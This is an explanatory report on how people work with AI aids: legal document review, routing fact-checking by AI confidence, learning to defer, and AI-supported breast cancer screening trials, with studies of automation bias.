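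An older experiment also suggests that pointing readers to the original text can work better than describing it. In early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024, *Building a Better Lawyer*) had 206 law students read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. One group saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint. A second saw AI highlighting in the complaint, with darker shading on words that had more influence on the model's summary. A third saw both, and a fourth had no AI help.

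Students with highlighting alone took 941 seconds on average, about 30% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by those working unaided. Summaries made no measurable difference to speed, and students with both aids were slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

The summaries had little chance of helping with this task. One question asked in which state a debt buyer had an address for service, and a one-sentence summary of the whole lawsuit would not include that detail. Nielsen and colleagues could not explain why the highlighting worked, since students did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted. They chose only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI summary fit to publish, which was true of 58 of the 100 they considered. The experiment therefore does not show how readers respond when the AI is wrong.

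Longer summaries contain more of the answers but take longer to verify. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a lawyer who has to choose between two AI summaries of a witness's testimony by comparing them with each other and with the long transcript. Some lawyers want summaries anyway. In the interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), four participants preferred summaries to a tool that emphasised the important words in the text. One reason given was that summaries suit people who might otherwise not read the document at all. Those readers are unlikely to check a summary against its source.

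### From the trial to the courthouse

The biggest obstacle to applying the trial's results to the court is that the students and the court make opposite mistakes. Nearly 90% of the students' accuracy gain came from fewer wrong rejections, but the court rejected none of the requests in the audited sample on these grounds. Because the court has almost no wrong rejections to remove, the tool would have to help by getting staff to object more often. The eight extra defects that students caught are some evidence that it could, but far weaker evidence than the overall accuracy gain suggests.

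The students' unaided results suggest that a checklist could be a cheaper remedy. Without AI, they rejected eight of the 11 disqualifying cases. They had fresh training, up to ten minutes for each case and a checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include. The checklist alone might have prompted some of those rejections, but both groups had it, so the trial cannot isolate its effect. A court could try one at very little cost, although unaided students with a checklist also rejected many valid claims.

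Court attorneys have often handled hundreds of cases and received feedback from judges, so they may be better than students at recognising a wrong recommendation. They may also gain less from help locating facts. Nielsen and colleagues cite two studies in which law students and judges behaved differently in experiments, but suggest that the difference may be smaller for locating facts than for deciding who should win.

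The effect of a four-minute limit is also hard to predict. Worledge and colleagues expect that hurried reviewers without the tool would miss more defects, which would increase the tool's advantage. They add that if both groups used all the available time, the tool would save no time. Hurried reviewers with the tool might also stop opening the citations, which would remove the main protection against its mistakes. However, students with the tool averaged 4.3 minutes for the seven requirements, which is close to the court's pace.

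The cases were realistic, since they came from the court's files. But a student who reviews a dozen of them has little time to become complacent, while an attorney may check the tool less after seeing it be right several hundred times.

The same court is testing Learned Hand, an AI tool whose output is harder to verify. It summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, and half a dozen civil judges began using it in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Judges must review and edit each draft. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, warned that a draft greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. The judge still has to read the motions to find an argument that a draft left out. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported in May that the company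 behind the tool says it tests for accuracy but had not published any results.

Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reported in August that researchers were piloting and evaluating the Default Assistant in the court, under a grant programme that provides up to three years of support. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study of its effects on debt cases, which could show whether staff keep checking the citations. To find defects that both the tool and staff miss, the researchers would also need to audit a random sample of cases in which the tool marked every requirement "satisfied".

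## A fact-checking experiment on which cases to send to people

In the Los Angeles trial, students checked every recommendation the tool made, including those that were almost certainly right. Many AI systems attach a probability to each answer, so an organisation could let the AI decide the items with very high or very low probabilities and send people only the rest. Some breast screening programmes already use an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists read a scan. Routing by confidence requires only one model, rather than the two needed to route by disagreement, as in literature screening.

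The designer of such a system must decide which cases to send to people, and whether those people should see the AI's probability. Seeing it gives them more information, but it could also sway them or make them look less carefully. In the working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky show how to answer both questions with a single set of measurements. They tested the method on 3,501 people who checked facts.

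### The automation rule

Suppose the task is to mark statements true or false, and the AI gives each one a probability x of being true. The method needs x to be calibrated, which means that 80% of the statements given a probability of 0.80 are true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. It is therefore as confident in its answer when x is 0.10 as when x is 0.90.

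Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x, and can also look for other evidence, decides correctly. To get the most correct answers, the designer should automate an item when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and send it to a person otherwise. Take two invented points. At x = 0.95, suppose V is 0.90. On 1,000 such statements the AI would make 50 errors and people would make 100, so the AI should settle them. At x = 0.60, suppose V is 0.72. The AI would make 400 errors and people 280, so people should judge them.

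In the first case, people could be right 95% of the time by copying the AI. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than that, so V(x) would never fall below max(x, 1 − x). Automation can therefore raise accuracy only where people make poor use of the AI's probability, though it can still save time elsewhere.

The same function, V, shows whether people should see the exact probability. A designer could blur it, for example by showing 0.50 for a mixture of statements at 0.40 and 0.60. Blurring helps only if people are more accurate at 0.50 than they are on average at 0.40 and 0.60. If V is convex (its graph curves upwards), blurring never helps, so it is best to show the exact number. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or how varied the blurred cases are.

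### The experiment

The statements came from a research database based on Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, judged them without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues scored each statement using the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false" as the next word of its answer, rather than asking it how sure it was. They then sorted the scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group.

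In July 2024, 1,501 US adults recruited online each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of a further $20. After each statement they saw the right answer, which few reviewers of AI output do.

These participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but their accuracy varied differently with the AI's probability. At a probability of 0.50, where the AI's answer is no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time. At 0.81, they were right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. They did better than the AI between 0.33 and 0.69 and worse outside that range. A statistical test found no evidence against V being convex.

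Agarwal and colleagues used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024 they tested all five on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Statements the AI settles | What people see on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, probability shown | Below 0.33 or above 0.69 | The exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
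| Automation, probability hidden | Up to 0.39, or 0.68 and above | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| No automation, three-level signal | None | 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No automation, probability shown | None | The exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No automation, probability hidden | None | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Automating the cases where the AI was confident and sending the rest to people worked best. With the probability shown, this policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people judge everything with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Hiding the probability lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The statements sent to people had probabilities near the middle, and a number like 0.55 gives a reviewer very little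 information. When people judged every statement, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, because they also saw it for the confident cases.

Automation also saved more than half of the human time. People spent an average of about 45 seconds per statement when they judged every statement and saw the AI's probability. They spent 20 seconds under the best policy and 16 under the version that hid the probability, which automated a few more borderline cases. These averages include statements that nobody read.

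All five predictions fell within 1.6 points of the outcome, but the best policy's entire advantage over the AI alone was also 1.6 points. A joint test rejected the hypothesis that all five predictions were exactly right (p = 0.01). One reason for the errors is that the second group of participants was slightly less accurate than the first, even under the policy that both groups used. The predictions came closest for the two automation policies, which were also the easiest to predict because Agarwal and colleagues calculated accuracy on the automated statements from the AI's calibrated probabilities. For those policies, the experiment tested only the predictions about statements that people judged.

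A more elaborate way of combining people and AI would have improved accuracy only slightly. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to both the participants' stated probabilities and the AI's, the model was right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best policy.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model

Since V describes people, not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a better model without recruiting anyone. They ran 5,000 of the statements through GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with web search on.

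| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people judge everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of the best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people would judge 455 of every 1,000 statements and prevent about 23 errors, raising accuracy by 2.3 points. With Sol, they would judge 139 and prevent about four errors, raising accuracy by 0.4 points. Having a person decide every case with Sol would reduce accuracy by more than three points.

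This calculation has not been tested with people working with Sol. It may overstate how well people would do. Participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which probably explains some of their advantage on the statements GPT-4o was unsure about. If Sol has already searched and still arrives at 0.50, another search by a person is less likely to settle the matter. People might also follow a model more readily once they know it is better, which would change V in the other direction.

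The database's labels also limit the precision. Agarwal and colleagues read 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label. At that rate, about 80 of every 1,000 statements would count as errors because of the label, far more than the four errors that people would prevent.

### Why people made too little use of the AI

Participants did worse than the AI on cases where the AI was confident because they gave its probability too little weight compared with their own information. They might have underrated the AI or overrated themselves, and their answers suggest that they overrated themselves. 29% of the statements they reported as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they reported as certainly true were false.

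To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues compared the participants with an ideal reasoner who had the same information. Correcting the weight that people gave their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting the weight they gave the AI.

A designer might try to compensate by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by showing 1.00 whenever the true figure is 0.75 or higher. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that once people learned what the inflated numbers meant, their accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they achieved when shown the AI's actual probabilities.

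Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 1.00 than when it gave 0.50. This apparent complacency made their own information only slightly less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with a recruitment experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which effort fell so far that people did better with a less precise AI.

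Radiologists under-used AI for a different reason, according to Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest x-rays from a set of 324 past patients, with and without an AI's probabilities for possible findings. The standard for accuracy was the average opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, who moved towards its probabilities when they saw them. Seeing the probabilities made the radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability near zero, but less accurate when the probability was intermediate. These effects cancelled out, so average accuracy did not improve.

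Both papers describe how people combine evidence with a formula that uses log-odds, L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). In the simple case where half of all items are positive, it becomes

L(final answer) = b × L(AI's probability) + d × L(own probability)

An ideal reasoner with two independent pieces of evidence gives each a weight of 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly the right weight (an estimated 0.8) but gave their own information far too much (1.6). The radiologists gave their own information roughly the right weight (an estimated 0.88) but gave the AI far too little (0.26).

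The two mistakes can lead to the same decision. Suppose a person's own evidence puts the probability of "true" at 25% and the AI puts it at 80%. The ideal reasoner arrives at 57% and answers "true". The fact-checkers' weights give 34% and the radiologists' weights give 35%, so both groups would answer "false".

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's probability as independent evidence, although it came from the same x-ray they were reading. If a radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow and the AI's probability reflects that shadow, adding the two together counts it twice. This explains how the AI could harm their work, since double counting could push a correct answer in the wrong direction. Underweighting the AI would only have reduced its benefit.

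The fact-checking paper's explanation is that professionals know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the two also differed in task, AI and method. The fact-checking analysis first converts people's unaided answers into calibrated probabilities, so overconfidence shows up as excess weight on their own information. The radiology analysis mainly takes the unaided answers as given, although Agarwal and colleagues report similar results after recalibrating them.

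The two experiments support routing cases in much the same way. In radiology, the best policy gave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's probability. In fact-checking, showing the probability on uncertain cases did no harm but had almost no benefit. The Los Angeles tool helped its users more, perhaps because it supplied passages they could check, whereas a probability alone gives them nothing to check.

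### Learning to defer

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name "learning to defer". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides what goes to the expert. They count the classifier's errors on the items it keeps and the expert's errors on the items passed on, so training can focus the classifier on items that the expert finds hard. Because that count is difficult to minimise directly, they minimise a smoother quantity and prove that, with enough data, it leads to the same solution. Later research, including *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), covers several experts and advice for the expert.

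A rejector can use the content of each item as well as the AI's confidence. If people are good at checking dates but poor at checking sports statistics, the rejector can learn to send them statements about dates. The rule based on V(x), however, treats all statements with the same probability alike.

Agarwal and colleagues object that these methods treat human accuracy as fixed, when people respond to what the AI shows them and to the mix of cases they receive. For their three-level signal, a designer relying on the accuracy of people who had not seen any signal would have expected 61% accuracy on statements that the AI rated probably false and 74% on those it rated probably true. People who saw the signal achieved 73% and 78%, close to the 73% and 79% that V predicted. A designer could avoid this mistake by collecting new decisions under the new arrangement, but would have to do so for every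 arrangement under consideration.

### Errors that no person sees

Reviewers never see the items that the AI gets confidently wrong. Under the policy that hid the probability, the AI settled two groups of statements, with average probabilities of being true of 0.24 and 0.81. If those figures are calibrated, 24% of the statements it marked false were true, and 19% of those it marked true were false. The published averages imply that the two groups made up about two-thirds of all statements and contained roughly half of the remaining errors. The errors in these groups belong to the first term of the residual error formula, e(1 − s). Calibration predicts how many of these errors there will be but doesn't help find them.

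A cut-off of 0.69 is a low bar for letting a machine decide. It suits lay people who spend less than a minute on each statement. Reviewers with more skill or time would have a higher V, so the rule would send them more cases. An organisation would therefore have to measure V with its own staff and cases, and it would need reliable correct answers to score its staff against. The sections on legal review and literature screening show how hard those answers are to get.

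Probabilities can also be calibrated on average but badly wrong for one kind of item. In an invented example, the AI gives 10,000 statements a probability of 0.95, and 9,500 of them are true. However, 1,000 of the statements concern a recent event, and only 700 of those are true, so they account for 300 of the 500 errors. If people would be right about 80% of these 1,000 statements, sending them all to people would cut those errors from 300 to 200. The routing rule sends none of them, because 0.95 is far above the cut-off. Someone would discover the problem only by sampling the automated items.

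### Confidence that a model states in words

Many AI products provide only a confidence figure that the model writes in its answer, which can be a much poorer guide to which cases people should review than next-word probabilities. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state a probability, the stated numbers classified 67.5% of statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for the next-word probabilities. Marking every statement true would have been right about 66% of the time. The stated numbers also often appeared to be rounded, which can give different answers the same number. Recalibration can correct numbers that are consistently too high or too low, but it cannot separate good answers from bad ones that share a number.

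Users can't easily obtain next-word probabilities from newer reasoning models, so Agarwal and colleagues had to rely on the confidence numbers that Sol stated. Classifications based on these numbers were 80.4% accurate without web search. That made them far more useful than GPT-4o's stated numbers, though Sol may simply have known more of the answers. The comparison measured how often the classifications were right on one set of Wikipedia statements, not how closely Sol's stated confidence matches its accuracy before recalibration. A legal team would have to check that on its own documents before using such numbers to decide which documents no person will read.

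### When some errors cost more

The simplest form of the rule counts all errors equally, but its answer can reverse when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that, in the earlier invented case where x is 0.95 and V is 0.90, letting a false statement through is ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, so the first carries a penalty of 10 and the second a penalty of 1. Of 100 such statements, five are false. If the AI marks all 100 true, it lets five false statements through, for a total penalty of 50. If people let two false statements through and reject eight true ones, their total is 28. People are then the better choice, although they make twice as many errors. V(x) combines both kinds of error in one figure, so a designer would have to measure them separately.

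Agarwal and colleagues did include unequal costs in the radiology study. They inferred from the radiologists' decisions that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as costly as a missed finding, and they priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They then varied the cost of a miss for one common finding, airspace opacity. If a miss cost less than $100, the best policy was to let the AI decide almost every case alone. As the cost rose, the best policy involved radiologists in up to 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI's probability.

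## Breast cancer screening: AI decides how many radiologists read each scan

In the fact-checking experiment, the most accurate policy let the AI decide the statements it was confident about without human review. AI has been used more cautiously in breast screening. In the two largest studies, from Sweden and Germany, at least one radiologist still read every scan (mammogram), and the AI affected how many radiologists read it and what they saw.

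Most European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. In Germany the two work independently, and if either finds the scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. The second reader finds some cancers that the first missed. But more than 99% of scans lead to no cancer diagnosis, and several countries are short of breast radiologists.

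### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether most scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in the Lancet.

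In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists.

About 90% of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, 100 scans need about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, close to the trial's figure of 44.2%.

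| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The group sizes are from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the detection and workload figures from the trial's earlier papers. Detection was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9–51%).

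### Interval cancers as a count of misses

A detection rate counts only the cancers found at screening. If a scan gets a low score and its only reader misses a cancer, no one does a biopsy and the cancer isn't counted. It may be found months later, when the woman notices a lump. Gommers and colleagues defined interval cancers as those that screening had not detected and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting them serves a similar purpose to an elusion sample in legal review, but it covers all the women in the trial.

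The count of interval cancers includes more than reading errors. Interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some were visible on the scan and the reader missed them, but others grew quickly afterward or could not be seen on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31%). The count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that a reader misses but the next screening finds. It is still the most useful figure on misses because it doesn't depend on what the AI or the radiologist noticed at the time.

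MASAI's published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. A difference of 11 cancers in over 100,000 women could easily be chance (p = 0.41), but the news site ecancer reported that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%, and *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) called the decrease significant.

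The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at stage T2 or above, which generally means larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. The trial does establish that Swedish radiologists did 44% fewer readings without a large rise in the cancers that screening missed.

### The German study

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI features in the viewing software, made by the German company Vara.

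Before anyone reads the scans, the software tags those it rates as highly unsuspicious as "normal". It tagged 57% of all scans this way. For the 1.5% it rates as highly suspicious, it uses a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the scan without seeing the AI's rating. If the radiologist calls it normal, an alert appears with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist has to reconsider, then accept or reject the alert.

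| Safety net in the AI group | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have spotted some of them without the alert. The radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts they saw, and nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts they rejected had cancer.

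Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimate a detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7–30.8%). The recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are statistical estimates because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Each radiologist chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, and a scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it.

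The radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before choosing which viewer to use. Some read all the tagged scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The AI group therefore received more of the easy scans. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis plan to give more weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the pair of readers and the AI's tag.

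| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It addresses a real problem, and alternative methods gave similar answers. Eisemann and colleagues also ran the model on a placebo, where AI should have made no difference, and found an effect of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias may remain. The study's author affiliations also include Vara. PRAIM is good evidence that the system can work with 119 radiologists and five makes of scanner, but MASAI's randomised comparison is better evidence of how much AI improves detection.

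### Before the reader or after

In MASAI, the radiologist can see the AI's marks while reading a scan. The marks can draw attention to a faint abnormality, but the radiologist may search unmarked areas less carefully. PRAIM's safety net avoids this because the radiologist has to decide first, so the lack of an alert can't influence that initial judgment. A false alert may still lead a radiologist to recall a healthy woman.

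However, PRAIM's "normal" tag appears before radiologists read the scan, and it changed how they worked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on safety-net scans. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may "exploit automation bias" to discourage unnecessary recalls.

It may also have discouraged necessary ones. By their counts, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the AI rated normal, or one in about 7,700. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164, or one in about 4,300. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. This is weak evidence, because the comparison is unadjusted, the numbers are small, and some control-group readers had seen the tags in their worklists. But it is what one would expect if some readers simply trusted the tag.

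Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, reading the tagged scans led to 1,905 recalls for those 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven across the whole group. This is a serious argument for fully automating the reading of tagged scans, but the calculation leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

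A third option is to hide the AI's opinion from the radiologists until they have finished. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the AI acted as an independent reader and could send a scan to the consensus conference even if the radiologists had seen nothing, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues cite the study's finding that one radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. That arrangement uses one fewer radiologist per scan and keeps the first judgment independent.

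The AI can still influence radiologists who decide before seeing its output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise. When they changed a rating, they said they had overlooked something about as often as they said they trusted the AI over their own judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. MASAI and PRAIM differ in software, country and design, so comparing their overall results cannot show whether it works better for radiologists to decide before or after seeing the AI's output.

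### Radiologists given wrong advice

The best-known evidence that AI can mislead mammogram readers is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

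| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes are from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Wrong advice cut accuracy by nearly half even in the very experienced group, whose members averaged more than 15 years of practice.

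The radiologists had advice on every mammogram, so the experiment did not measure how often they would have been right alone. The gap between the two columns therefore includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. No patient's care depended on the answers. BI-RADS has several categories, and it is easier to copy a suggested one than to overlook a tumour because the AI has not marked it.

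Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested that second kind of mistake with real software. Ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and the same cases with AI six weeks later, while a camera tracked their eyes. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They fixed their eyes on those scans slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

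Of 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without, so they were not simply obeying it. Both results would also follow if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib as saying that search behaviour changed only when the AI was wrong, which counts against that explanation. Hall adds that the readers had little previous experience with AI, so the results may not apply to people who use it daily.

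Other recent studies found benefits or smaller harms. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast screening radiologists read mammograms more accurately and paid more attention to suspicious areas with AI than without it, according to RSNA (2025). A week after the Taib study appeared in Radiology in July 2026, the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' detection rate closer to that of breast specialists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

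Experience seems to protect readers better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without AI. An expert can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but gets no clue about where to look when the AI misses a tumour.

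### How screening improves with biased readers

The results of the experiments and the MASAI trial are compatible, mainly because the AI is wrong far less often in screening than in the experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the advice wrong in the main set, and their inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time overall. If only 3% of the advice had been wrong and the readers had been equally susceptible to it, they would have been right about 78% of the time. In the Taib study, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers because the researchers had selected the cases to include many of its errors.

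Norwegian data give a better idea of how often AI results are falsely reassuring. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI gave its top score of 10 to 92.7% of the cancers that double reading had found, 40.0% of the interval cancers and 9.1% of the scans with no cancer. The table below applies these percentages to 10,000 women with cancer rates like those in MASAI's control group.

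| Illustration for 10,000 women | Scores 1–9, one reader | Score 10, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | about 9,040 | about 960 |
| Cancers that double reading would find | 4 | 46 |
| Interval cancers | 11 | 7 |
| Cancers as a share of scans | 1 in 630 | 1 in 18 |

Removing the second reader from 90% of scans therefore puts only about four detectable cancers per 10,000 at risk of being missed, and the remaining reader will probably find some of them. The Transpara version used in MASAI gave its top score to a somewhat smaller share of the cancers found at screening (87.1%), which would raise the number at risk from four to about six. MASAI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women in the AI group, and that figure already accounts for any the lone readers missed. Even if a low score misled the reader on all six of those scans, the programme would still find more cancers overall.

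Radiologists' work is most useful in the pile that two of them read. It contains nearly 80% of the cancers in the illustration, including seven that double reading without AI would have missed. Cancer is also about eight times as common there as in the unsorted scans, and people in search experiments are more willing to report a target when targets are less rare. In the larger pile, cancer is about a quarter as common as in the unsorted scans, so a lone reader might become more reluctant to recall anyone, though there are few visible cancers there to miss.

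Readers also have to avoid recalling women just because the AI gave them a high score, since 17 out of 18 women in the smaller pile are healthy. They evidently managed this in MASAI. About 10% of women got the top score, but among the first 80,033 participants, the recall rate was only 2.2% in the AI group, compared with 2.0% under standard reading. A score of 10 means the scan needs a careful look, whereas the ratings in the Dratsch experiment gave readers an answer they could copy.

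Automation bias can still harm an individual woman. If her tumour is visible but the AI gives her scan a low score, one radiologist reads it instead of two, and that radiologist may be less vigilant than usual. MASAI's results mean that the extra cancers detected outnumbered those missed this way. A programme could still reduce these misses by having a second radiologist who has not seen the score check a sample of low-scoring scans.

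### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused the woman symptoms. She may have surgery or radiotherapy without benefit, and nobody can tell from her case alone that the treatment was unnecessary. Sánchez notes that none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

In the trial, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 additional cancers were probably ones that screening would otherwise have found a round later, and others may have been overdiagnosed. Chance could also account for part of the gap. Sensitivity doesn't separate these possibilities, because it includes overdiagnosed cancers as correct detections. If all 65 were overdiagnosed and left out, sensitivity in the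 AI group would be about 77% instead of 80.5%, closer to the control group's 73.8%.

PRAIM gives more reason for concern. About 60% of the extra cancers it found were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which in some women never become invasive. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be chance. Eisemann and colleagues raise this concern themselves and say the balance will only become clear after two to three years of follow-up.

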